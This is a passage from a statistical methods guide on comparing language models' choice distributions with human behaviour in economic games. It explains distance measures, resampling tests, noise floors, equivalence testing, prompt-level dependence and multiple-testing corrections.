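The result is in dollars because it is also the average distance choices would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. To turn C into the human group, we would move 30% of its gifts from $20 to $50, which gives 0.3 × $30 = $9. Many researchers therefore call the measure the earth mover's distance.

For a model that always gives the same amount, W₁ is the average distance between that amount and a person's gift. This average is smallest at the human median, so among such models W₁ favours the median, just as the win rate favours the mode. In the example, exactly half of people give $20 or less and the other half give $50, so every amount from $20 to $50 is a median, and a model that always gave any one of them would have a W₁ of $21. W₁ is zero only when a model's distribution matches the human distribution exactly, and C's imperfect mix has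 a lower W₁ than any constant answer.

Researchers often divide W₁ by the width of the scale so they can average it over games. A W₁ of $21 becomes 0.21 if they divide by the $100 a dictator could give, and 0.42 if they divide by $50, the most anybody gave. Normalised distances from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same denominator.

The Cramér-von Mises statistic also uses the gap along the whole curve, but it squares the gap and weights it by the number of choices at each amount instead of by dollars. Write h(x) for the share of all choices, human and model pooled, that fall on x. Leaving out a factor for the number of answers, the statistic is

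CvM = Σₓ h(x) [F(x) − G(x)]²

This makes it sensitive to moderate gaps that persist over many choices. Like D, it depends only on the order of the choices. The Anderson-Darling statistic adds a further weight, with H for the pooled CDF:

AD = Σₓ h(x) [F(x) − G(x)]² / (H(x) [1 − H(x)])

The denominator in the Anderson-Darling statistic is largest in the middle of the distribution, where chance also moves an empirical CDF the most. With 50 answers, the typical chance error is about 7 percentage points where the true height is 50%, but only 3 points where it is 5%. A gap of 10 points could therefore easily be due to chance in the middle but is much less likely to be near the ends, so the test gives gaps there more weight. The test is a good choice when a small group at one extreme matters, such as the people who open a single box in the bomb risk game.

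A study can use a test statistic and a distance for different purposes. *ThreadBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated online discussions, uses KS and a rank test to decide whether a simulation passes and W₁ to describe how large the remaining difference is. This is sensible because, with enough answers, a test will detect a difference too small to matter.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, use the KS test to answer two different questions about the same data. In their main game, eleven players each name a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If every player reasons the game through, they all name 0, so Kader and Lee treat lower numbers as a sign of deeper strategic reasoning. They collected 100 answers from each of six models and compared them with the answers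 of 67 people in an earlier experiment.

A two-sided KS test uses the largest gap in either direction and can detect any kind of difference. A one-sided test uses only gaps in one direction, such as where the model's curve is above the human one. Kader and Lee run both one-sided tests and give a verdict only if exactly one of them finds a significant gap. If both do, the curves cross and neither distribution dominates. Model B would get no verdict under this rule, since its curve is 50 points below the human one at some amounts and 50 points above it at others.

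In the basic game, the two-sided tests showed that all six models differed from people. The one-sided tests showed that GPT-4 and three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Gemini 2.0 model) named lower numbers than people did. The cumulative curves for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 crossed the human curve.

Kader and Lee repeated the comparison for five variants of the game, which changed the multiplier or the number of players, or used the median instead of the average. The two-sided test was significant at the 5% level in 35 of the 36 comparisons between a model and people. The one-sided tests favoured the model in 10 comparisons and people in 10, and were inconclusive in the other 16. A two-sided test alone would not have shown the direction of the difference, or that many cases had no single direction.

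Each verdict relies partly on finding no significant gap in the other direction, and with 67 people the test could easily miss a small crossing. A lower number is also not always a better move, because somebody who names 0 loses if the other players name higher numbers, as people usually do. Kader and Lee acknowledge that more steps of reasoning do not always lead to a better outcome.

### Error in the average and error in the spread

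Wang and colleagues plot the CDFs of their models' choices next to the human ones, but they test for differences with t-tests, which compare only averages. Model B has exactly the human average of $29, so a t-test would show a significant difference only by chance, however many answers the researchers collected.

Their results include a case close to model B. DeepSeek-V3's average did not differ significantly from people's in either role of the ultimatum game. But the dispersion figures in the previous section imply that its standard deviation in those two roles averaged no more than about a third of the human figure for all five. The t-tests correctly found similar averages, but they could not show that the model's choices varied so much less than people's.

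Dowd's simulations include harder cases, in which two distributions have the same average and variance and differ only in shape. In one, the t-test detected no difference, as expected. In another, a Wasserstein test detected the difference 38% of the time, compared with 71% at the same sample size for Dowd's own statistic, which combines Wasserstein's distances with Anderson-Darling's weights.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, report two numbers alongside W₁ to show what kind of error a model makes. Mean mismatch is the absolute difference between the model's average and the human average, and dispersion mismatch is the absolute difference between the two standard deviations. The human standard deviation in the example is $22.1.

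| Model | Mean mismatch | Dispersion mismatch | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $21 | $22.1 | $21 |
| B | $0 | $22.1 | $21 |
| C | $9 | $4.8 | $9 |

W₁ is the same for A and B, although B errs only in spread and A errs in both spread and average. Knowing which kind of error a model makes can help to improve a simulation. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to explain its reasoning before it answered, the instruction mostly changed the average and did little to improve the spread.

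For A and C, W₁ equals the mean mismatch. This happens whenever one distribution dominates the other, because the gaps between the curves then all have the same sign and add up to the difference between the averages. When the curves cross, W₁ is larger than the mean mismatch. Even when W₁ equals the mean mismatch, the distributions can differ in more than their averages, as A's missing spread shows.

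The two mismatches also do not add up to W₁. For A, they sum to $43. Zhang and colleagues state that dispersion accounts for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of their nine experiments, but any such percentage depends on the rule used to divide the distance.

One rule that divides it exactly uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which squares the distance that each choice has to move before averaging. Its square has three parts:

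W₂² = (μ_q − μ_p)² + (σ_q − σ_p)² + 2σ_pσ_q(1 − r)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the choices made by people (p) and the model (q), and r is the correlation between the two sets of choices after each is sorted from smallest to largest. The third part measures differences in shape.

| Model | Average | Spread | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 441 | 489 | 0 | 930 |
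| B | 0 | 489 | 0 | 489 |
| C | 81 | 23 | 166 | 270 |

On this measure, A is further from people than B is, and most of C's error is in the shape of its distribution. Comparing only the mean and dispersion would understate C's error, and in an extreme case could miss a model's error entirely. For example, a model that gave $7 half of the time and $51 the other half would have an average of $29 and a standard deviation of $22, almost exactly the same as people, although nobody in the human group gives either amount. Its W₁ would be $5.20.

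### Options without an order

Some questions have answers with no natural order, such as "Spend some and save some" in the household survey that Saxena and colleagues used. A CDF for such answers would depend on the arbitrary order in which they were listed, so researchers compare the human and model shares, pₖ and qₖ, directly.

**Total variation** is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

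Total variation is the smallest fraction of choices that would have to change for the two distributions to match. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) also describes it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The KS statistic covers only events of the form "a choice of at most x", so it cannot exceed total variation.

**KL divergence**, D(p‖q), is the measure that the previous section compared with the win rate.

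**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each side with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

It is symmetric and never infinite. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1.

**Chi-square divergence** divides each squared difference by the human share:

χ² = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² / pₖ

The same error therefore counts for more on an option that few people choose. C's share is 30 points too high at $20, which 20% of people choose, and 30 points too low at $50, which 50% choose. The first error contributes 0.45 and the second contributes 0.18.

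If we treat the amounts in the example as mere labels, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.31 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Chi-square | 1 | infinite | 0.63 |
| KL | infinite | infinite | 0.40 |

C is closest to people on every finite value, but B now does much worse than A. When order is ignored, $29 is no nearer to $20 than $100 is, so B's choice counts as entirely different from every person's. Ignoring order suits a list of job titles but not dollar amounts. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument about agreement scales, where a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count for less than a shift to "strongly disagree".

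KL becomes infinite when the model never chooses an option that some people choose, and chi-square becomes infinite when the model chooses an option that nobody chooses. To avoid infinite values, Saxena and colleagues replace 1% of every distribution with a uniform one, so that each of K options has a share of at least 0.01/K. If a model never chooses options that are common among people, its KL divergence depends largely on the percentage the researcher replaces. With four options ($0, $20, $29 and $50), A's KL divergence is 2.8 bits with a 1% mixture and 4.5 bits with a 0.1% mixture, while C's stays at about 0.4.

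Saxena and colleagues find that KL favours the Decision Models over language models even more strongly than W₁ does. They attribute this to KL's heavy penalty for bins in which a language model has no answers.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks most human. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) compared twelve models with people who rated their belief in a statement on a five-point scale. Llama 3.2 3B was closest to people by KL divergence, and Llama 3 70B was closest by W₁. The worst model also differed between the two measures. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict when they simulated a survey of cybersecurity staff. The models seemed close to the human answers under Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most were far away under chi-square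 because they gave too much weight to options that few people chose.

### Choices heaped on round numbers

In most money games, people's choices pile up on round amounts such as $20 and $50. Suppose a model copied the human group in the example but added $1 to every gift. Most observers would call the two sets of choices nearly identical, and W₁ is only $1. But the model's curve rises $1 later than the human one, so the curves are 50 percentage points apart between $50 and $51. D is therefore 0.5, the same as for a model that always gives $50. Total variation is 1, its maximum, because the two sets of choices have no amount in common.

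Grouping amounts into bins reduces this problem but creates others. With bins ten dollars wide, B's $29 falls in the same bin as the human subjects' $20. B's total variation drops from 1 to 0.8 and its chi-square divergence from infinity to 4, while its W₁, measured between the midpoints of the bins, remains $21. Moving every choice to the midpoint of a ten-dollar bin changes W₁ by at most $10, but a measure that treats the bins as labels has no such limit in dollars.

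The Cramér-von Mises statistic uses the gap between the two CDFs at each chosen amount. When many choices share an amount, that gap depends on whether the CDF includes them. The usual definition, "at most x", includes all of them. If researchers record the money that a dictator keeps instead of the money given away, the order reverses and the statistic can change, although the choices are the same. *ELKI* (2019), the documentation of a data-analysis library, uses a correction by Scholz and Stephens for the Anderson-Darling test, which counts half of the tied choices as below x. The table applies all three methods to the Cramér-von Mises formula, with people and model weighted equally.

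| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount given, all ties counted | 0.039 | 0.164 | 0.032 |
| Amount kept, all ties counted | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.032 |
| Half of the ties counted | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.016 |

B is four times as far from people as A with the first method, just as far with the second and about half as far with the third. D and W₁ are the same whether researchers record the amount given or the amount kept. A study that uses Cramér-von Mises or Anderson-Darling on heaped choices should therefore state how it handles ties.

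Ties also distort the p-value usually reported with D, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. The textbook formula assumes that no two choices are equal. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) notes that sorting measurements into bins creates ties and makes the p-values too large. A significant KS result on round-number choices is therefore still credible, but a non-significant one is weaker evidence of similarity than its p-value suggests.

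## What does resampling add, and how many answers are needed?

A random group of people never matches the full human records exactly, and neither would a few dozen answers from a model that copied people perfectly. Researchers therefore need to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. Resampling estimates this with a simulation that reuses the observed answers thousands of times. The textbook formula for the KS statistic gives poor estimates when many choices fall on the same round numbers, and the Wasserstein distance and the win rate have no equally simple formula.

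### The permutation test

Konstantinou, Mrkvička and Myllymäki (2024), in *The power of visualizing distributional differences*, describe the permutation version of the KS test. The same steps work for any distance:

1. Calculate the distance between the model's answers and the human answers.
2. Put all the answers in one pool and ignore who gave them.
3. Draw as many answers as the model gave, without replacement, and label them "model". Label the rest "human".
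4. Calculate the distance between the two new groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 9,999.
6. Count the real distance among the results, which makes 10,000. The p-value is the share of them at least as large as the real one.

If the model and the people choose from the same distribution, every way of splitting the pooled answers between them is equally likely. Suppose three people give $0, $20 and $50, and a model gives $50 three times. The largest gap between the two CDFs is two thirds. There are 20 ways to label three of the six answers "model", and eight of them put $0 and $20 in the same group, which gives a gap of two thirds. The p-value is 8/20, or 0.4, so three answers on each side are too few to show a difference.

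For a win rate, step 1 measures how far the model's win rate is from that of human self-play, in either direction. Each shuffle requires recalculating the share of each choice in the group labelled "human", because those shares determine who wins. With tens of thousands of human records the shares barely change, so a shortcut is to draw many random groups of people, each as large as the model's set of answers, and find how often a group's win rate is at least as far from self-play as the model's.

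Suppose the twenty imaginary dictators represent a large population with the same shares. Random groups of 30 people would have an average win rate of 37.5%, typically missing that figure by about 4.4 points. A model that always gives $50 has a win rate of 65%, which is above the average by more than six times that typical miss. The test would therefore reject the hypothesis that the model's answers came from a random group of people, even though the model easily beats the human baseline.

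### Heaped choices and the textbook threshold

The textbook KS test declares a difference significant at the 5% level when

D > 1.36 / √(nm / (n + m))

where n is the number of model answers and m the number of human answers. For the 100 model answers and 67 people in Kader and Lee's main game, the threshold is 0.21. When the human sample is very large, the formula shrinks to 1.36/√n, which gives 0.25 for 30 model answers.

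The constant 1.36 assumes large samples and choices that can fall anywhere on a scale, so that chance can produce a gap at many points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a gap can appear only in the share of players who cooperate. Suppose a model cooperates exactly as often as people do, 45.12% of the time, and a researcher collects 30 of its answers. The textbook test would wrongly report a difference in about 0.9% of such experiments instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test against a very large human sample would do so in about 4.5%.

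The textbook test is conservative, so it misses more real differences than the permutation test does. If the model's true cooperation rate were 65%, the textbook test would detect the difference in 36% of experiments and the permutation test in 51%.

Shuffling works better because it keeps the ties, so each simulated difference comes from data with the same repeated values as the real data. Konstantinou and colleagues point out that ties can still make a permutation test slightly conservative, as the 4.5% shows, but it remains valid for small samples and for choices from a short list of options. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) proves that the permutation KS test has a power guarantee similar to the textbook version's, without needing the textbook formula.

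### The bootstrap

A permutation test estimates how large a difference would be if there were nothing to find. A bootstrap estimates how much a measured distance or win rate would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment:

1. Draw n answers with replacement from the model's n answers, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the human answers, unless there are so many that their error is negligible.
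3. Calculate the distance or the win rate from the new samples.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 thousands of times.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Saxena and colleagues use 10,000 such repetitions to compare pairs of models, resampling each model's 50 calls per game and, in the household survey, the 1,000 personas. The win rates varied far more across resamples than the KL divergences did, which they attribute to each draw counting as either a win or not.

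Bootstrap intervals fail when a model gives the same answer in every session. If all thirty gifts are $50, every resample is identical and the interval has no width. But if the model gives some other answer with probability π, the chance of seeing none in 30 sessions is (1 − π)³⁰, which stays above 5% until π reaches 9.5%. A model that gives other answers nearly one time in ten could therefore still produce thirty identical ones. Against the imaginary dictators, those unseen answers could lower the win rate from 65% to about 59%.

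A distance between two distributions cannot be negative, and resampling adds noise of its own, so a bootstrap interval for a distance usually lies above zero even when the model matches the human distribution exactly. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of a difference.

### Sessions and draws

Mei and colleagues compute each win rate from 10,000 random draws, which leaves a simulation error of at most √(0.25/10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The error from having few sessions is much larger, around 4.4 points for 30 answers from a copy of the imaginary dictators, and more draws do not reduce it. A significance test that treated the draws as 10,000 observations would count a 1.4-point difference between two win rates as significant, although 30 new sessions could easily reverse it.

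With about 30 sessions, GPT-4's shortfall of 2.5 points as an ultimatum responder is too small to interpret.

The number of sessions also needs checking. Mei and colleagues give 30 as the default and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma, but neither is consistent with GPT-4's reported cooperation rate of 91.67%. The nearest possible rates are 90% and 93.3% with 30 sessions, and 91.1% and 92.2% with 90. Cooperation in 55 of 60 sessions would give the reported rate.

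Their standard errors imply the same number. Against the human mix of choices, a player who defects earns $300 more on average than one who cooperates, so the standard error of GPT-4's average payoff should be 300 × √(0.9167 × 0.0833/n). This equals the published $10.70 when n is 60. The same calculation for GPT-3.5, also with n = 60, gives its published $16.38, although the note under those figures lists 30 samples.

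GPT-4 cooperated in 55 of 60 sessions, which gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 96% for its cooperation rate. Its win rate would then lie between about 1.6% and 8.2%, far below the human 24.8%, so 60 sessions are enough to detect a difference this large.

### The noise floor

A distance calculated from samples is above zero even when both come from the same population. At each amount, luck puts one CDF a little above or below the other, and because a distance counts gaps in both directions as positive, they do not cancel. If the human sample is very large and the model is a perfect copy, the expected Wasserstein-1 distance is roughly

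W₁ ≈ 0.8 × Σⱼ √(F(aⱼ)[1 − F(aⱼ)] / n) × (aⱼ₊₁ − aⱼ)

This floor is about $3.50 for a copy of the imaginary dictators with 30 answers. The table shows how it and the other limits change with the number of model answers, again assuming a very large human sample. The last two columns use the imaginary dictators' shares.

| Model answers | 5% threshold for D (textbook) | Unseen answers compatible with identical ones | Average W₁ of a perfect copy | Typical error in a perfect copy's win rate |
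|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | up to 9.5% | $3.50 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 0.14 | up to 3.0% | $1.90 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | up to 0.3% | $0.60 | 0.8 points |

The floor falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so a model tested 30 times tends to appear further from human subjects than the same model tested 1,000 times. A ranking of models is unfair if some gave more answers than others.

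Researchers can estimate the floor from human data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared models with 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. Cummins randomly split the people into two halves 2,000 times and measured the Wasserstein distance between the halves each time. On a scale of belief in a just world, the distance between halves was 0.05, with 95% of splits between 0.02 and 0.09. The distance between people and models averaged 0.19 over about 250 combinations of model and prompt. On a scale of feelings about racial groups, the distances were closer, at 0.03 between halves and 0.07 between people and models.

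Splitting the sample makes the floor too high, however, because each half has only 42 or 43 people, while the comparison with a model uses all 85 people and up to 85 simulated ones. Doubling both samples lowers the expected distance by about 30%, so the floors should be nearer 0.035 and 0.02. The models' average distances were well above the floor with or without this correction, but a floor that is too high would make a borderline model look closer to the human data than it is.

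The floor can also be too low. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes economic games, resamples the human answers 1,000 times, each time drawing as many as there were originally, and uses the average distance from the original data as the floor. If a game has thousands of human answers, this floor will be close to zero, and a model that matched human behaviour perfectly but gave only 100 answers could not be expected to reach it. The safest floor comes from human groups exactly as large as the model's set of answers.

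Small human samples also raise the floor. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* notes that finer demographic categories leave fewer respondents to compare with, which can make the human distribution unstable.

### Showing that two distributions are close

Mei and colleagues say that a model passes if its responses "cannot be statistically distinguished" from those of randomly selected people. Taken literally, this criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment, because a test on few answers can usually detect only large differences. A non-significant result may mean that the model matches people or that the researcher collected too few answers to detect a difference.

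Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even tiny differences become significant. With 100,000 model answers and an even larger human sample, the KS threshold is 0.004, so a difference of half a percentage point would be significant. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) therefore report D itself instead of its p-value in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, which tests how well models draw random numbers.

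Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin ε, the largest difference that would not matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the real difference δ is at least that large:

H₀: |δ| ≥ ε  against  H₁: |δ| < ε

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) writes this as two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, and a model has to pass both. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −ε and +ε.

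We can base the margin on the noise floor. If we draw random groups of 100 people from the prisoner's dilemma records, about 95% of the groups will have a cooperation rate within 10 points of the overall 45.12%. With a margin of 10 points, a model therefore passes if it differs from the overall rate by no more than a group of 100 people usually would. We have to fix the group size in advance, because the noise floor shrinks towards zero as the groups grow.

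The next table gives the approximate chance of passing under each rule, for a model that matches people exactly and for one that cooperates 10 points too often.

| Model answers | Too cooperative: no significant difference | Too cooperative: equivalent | Exact copy: equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 48% | 4% | 28% |
| 200 | 19% | 5% | 77% |
| 300 | 6% | 5% | 93% |

An exact copy shows no significant difference about 95% of the time at every sample size. With 30 answers, the overly cooperative model also shows no significant difference 86% of the time, so this result is almost no evidence of similarity. The equivalence test rarely accepts the overly cooperative model, but it needs at least about 70 answers to accept any model and about 300 to accept an exact copy reliably. Thirty answers can therefore show that a model is very different from people, but not that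 it matches them to within 10 points.

Simulations in *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, show similarly low power. The equivalence version of the test accepted truly equal models 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

Narrower margins require many more answers. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* suggests a typical margin of 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With that margin, testing the cooperation rate would take about 6,700 answers before an exact copy could pass.

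The noise floor can help researchers choose a margin, but the choice is still a judgement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also bases its margin on the differences between human annotators, but multiplies them by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8 to make the test stricter. Bin Tareaf instead published fixed margins before running any models: 5 points for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 7 points for the two trust amounts and 10 points for public goods contributions.

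An equivalence test on averages can miss differences in the rest of the distribution, as one of Bin Tareaf's results shows. People contribute about 50% of their money in the first round of the public goods game. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40%, with almost no variation between runs. Its confidence interval was therefore very narrow and sat at the edge of the 10-point margin, and the model passed. A researcher who cares about the whole distribution should also apply the margin to a distance such as W₁.

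It also helps to check whether a trivial simulation would pass the same test. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) compares the effects of interventions on people with those Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced in simulation. In one experiment the human effect was 0.007 standard deviations and the simulated effect was 0.028, which is equivalent within the margin of 0.10. But the human effect was so small that a simulation that always predicted no effect would also pass with any margin above 0.053. For choice distributions, the corresponding check is to run the test on a program that picks options at random. If that program passes too, the margin is too wide to be informative.

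### Repeated runs of one prompt

All the calculations so far treat the answers as independent, which is reasonable for estimating what one model does with one prompt if they are in fact independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) checked this for five runs per problem on coding tasks. Success rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between the first, second and later runs, and neighbouring runs agreed no more often than distant ones. Neither check could detect whether a provider had stored one response and returned it every time, in which case thirty identical gifts would be a single answer.

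Even separate runs share the same model and wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting them as separate participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prisoner's dilemma prompt listed the two actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 points. More runs with the original prompt would not have revealed this sensitivity to wording.

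Suppose a researcher writes five versions of the dictator prompt and collects 30 answers to each. The average gift differs between versions with a standard deviation of $8, and answers to the same version differ with a standard deviation of $5. Treating the 150 answers as independent gives a standard error of √((64 + 25)/150), or $0.77, for the overall average. Allowing for the five versions gives

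√(64/5 + 25/150) = $3.60

With 1,000 answers to each version, the standard error would still be $3.58. Spreading the same 150 answers over 50 versions, three to each, would reduce it to $1.20. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample sizes around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the number of answers.

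The bootstrap can reflect this by drawing prompt versions with replacement first and then answers within each version. In a permutation test, the researcher should shuffle whole prompts or runs, which may be too few to give a significant result. In Bin Tareaf's one-shot games, each changed version of the prompt had two runs of 50 games, against six runs of the original. There are 28 ways to choose two runs out of eight, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/28, or 0.07. This comparison can't reach significance at the 5% level, however many games each run contains, and Bin Tareaf reports those comparisons as descriptive only.

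The same reasoning applies to the games. GPT-4's lead over the human baseline averaged 5.7 points across Mei and colleagues' eight roles, but the differences had a standard deviation of 18 points between roles. If we treat the eight roles as a sample of the games that the researchers could have chosen, the standard error of the average is 6.4 points, which is larger than the lead. GPT-4's pass on these eight roles therefore gives little reason to expect a pass on eight others. This calculation is rough because the roles are not a random sample and some come in pairs from the same game, but the uncertainty is clearly much larger than an estimate from the session counts alone.

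Collecting more answers from a model can make a study of people worse. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, consider a researcher who uses simulated answers to estimate a human average. In their illustration, 40% of people give a certain answer but the model gives it 60% of the time. After about 18 simulated answers, the confidence interval around the model's average is too narrow to include the human figure, and further answers make the researcher more confident in the wrong number.

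Their remedy is to take questions that people have already answered and increase the number of simulated answers until the model's intervals start to miss the known human averages too often. They then use that number for new questions. Once corrected for a factor that widens the intervals, the number can be read as how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model. They find that this number varies considerably between models and between an opinion survey and a mathematics test.

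### Many tests at once

A study with several models, games and distances can easily involve a hundred tests. With just eight independent tests at the 5% level, even a model that chose exactly as people do would fail at least one 34% of the time.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in a family of tests at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Only the results before that point count as significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The researcher compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and counts that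 result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Four of these five results are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, suits a broad search for games in which models and people differ, while Holm suits a study in which a single false positive would change the conclusion.

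Strict corrections for multiple testing also require many resamples. Saxena and colleagues ran 80 tests of the Wasserstein distance in the economic games and used Holm's correction at the 1% level, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.01/80, or 0.000125. With 10,000 resamples, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0001, just below that threshold.

When a non-significant difference counts as a pass, correcting for multiple tests makes passing easier. Each added test lowers the p-value needed to find a difference, so a researcher could make a model look more human by testing more games. Equivalence tests do not have this flaw, because a stricter threshold makes it harder to declare two distributions close. If a model has to be equivalent to people in every game, no correction is necessary, but the requirement is hard to meet. With 300 answers per game, a model that exactly matched the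 human distributions and passed each of eight independent tests 93% of the time would pass all eight only 58% of the time.

Corrections cannot account for tests that a study leaves out. Cummins tested how well 232 combinations of model, settings and prompt reproduced the correlation between the two psychological scales, and compared their errors with the error from using one half of the human sample to predict the other half. On average, about 45% of the combinations beat this human benchmark in a given split of the sample, but at least one beat it in 99.7% of the splits. A researcher who tried them all and reported only the best would therefore almost always find a success. For this reason, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends that researchers define the full family of tests, including the variations in prompts and settings, before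 they collect any data.

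## Whose choices does a model's distribution stand for?

Collecting more answers from a model gives a more precise estimate of its choice distribution, but doesn't show which human distribution it should resemble. Mei and colleagues argue that a difference between the model's distribution and the human one is uninformative by itself, because the human choices vary between subjects, while a chatbot's vary within a single subject. They suggest that a chatbot's choices may vary about as much as one person's would over many repetitions of a game.

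The variance of any set of choices splits into these two parts:

total variance = average variance within subjects + variance between subjects' averages

Suppose half of a class always gives $0 in the dictator game and the other half always gives $50. The variance of the gifts is 625, all of it between students. In another class, every student tosses a coin each time to choose between $0 and $50. The variance is again 625, but all of it is within students. A researcher who sees only one gift per student cannot tell the classes apart. Yet a model that gives $50 every time would be ordinary in the first class but very strange in the second.

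### How much one person varies

Only repeated answers from the same people can separate stable differences between people from variation within a person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses 2,057 people who answered 49 questions on two occasions. Stable differences between people accounted for about 61% of the variance in the answers to a question, and variation within a person accounted for the other 39%. A typical person's standard deviation was therefore about 62% of the whole group's (the square root of 0.39).

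If choices in economic games followed the same pattern, one person's repeated choices would have a dispersion of about 0.14, compared with the 0.231 that Wang and colleagues measured for people as a group. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B all scored 0.110 or less, which would be too narrow even for a single person. The comparison is rough because people may be steadier in a simple game than on a questionnaire and, unlike a model in a new session, can remember what they chose last time.

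By contrast, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that individual people's scores hardly changed when they repeated a personality test, while a single model's scores did change between runs. A personality score combines many answers, so much of the noise in single answers presumably cancels out. So whether a chatbot varies too little or too much to represent one person depends on the task.

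Mei and colleagues' caution applies when a model is compared with one possible person, but not when it replaces a sample of people or chooses on behalf of many users. If a million people let GPT-4 decide their gift with Mei and colleagues' prompt, essentially all the recipients would get $50, whereas many human dictators give nothing. It makes no difference to the recipients that the lost variation was between subjects. Users' own instructions would restore some of that variation, so the size of the loss depends on how much the model's choice changes with the prompt.

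### Three readings

Liang distinguishes three ways to interpret a model that takes part in an experiment. Each calls for a different comparison.

| Reading | Source of the model's variation | Human counterpart | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative agent | Repeated runs of one prompt | A typical person | Win rate, or a comparison with one person's repeated choices |
| A whole population | Repeated runs, each counted as a different person | The spread of choices across people | A distance such as Wasserstein-1, judged against the noise floor |
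| A collection of identities | Different personas in the prompt | The people whom each persona describes | A comparison persona by persona, with the variance split within and between personas |

Liang places Mei and colleagues' work under the representative-agent reading. Liang argues against the population reading because their chatbots' choices varied far less than people's and mostly had a single peak where people's have several. If a model's run-to-run variation stood for disagreement among people, it would be larger on questions that divide people more. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) checks this with ratings of unusual spellings and reports that the model's spread followed the human spread poorly from item to item.

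The collection of identities has some support in Mei and colleagues' role prompts. When they told the chatbot to act as a mathematician in the ultimatum game, it accepted offers as low as $1. As a legislator, it mostly demanded $50. A model that looks rigid under one prompt can therefore produce varied choices under many, and its distribution is then a weighted average:

q(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ(x)

Here qᵢ(x) is the share of answers equal to x under persona i, and wᵢ is that persona's weight in the simulated group. A researcher who chose the weights after seeing the human data could mix mathematicians and legislators until the shares of low and high minimums matched, and the match would be no evidence that the model reproduces human variation. The weights therefore have to come from a source independent of those data, such as a census.

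### Turing Experiments

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) were the first to test the population reading explicitly, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. Their Turing Experiment requires a model to simulate a representative sample of participants in a particular study, rather than one arbitrary individual as in Turing's game. The simulation has to be "zero-shot", meaning that neither the procedure nor the model's training data includes earlier results from that experiment. They concede that this is hard to ensure with models that other companies have trained on huge collections of text, so they also wrote new versions of three of their four experiments.

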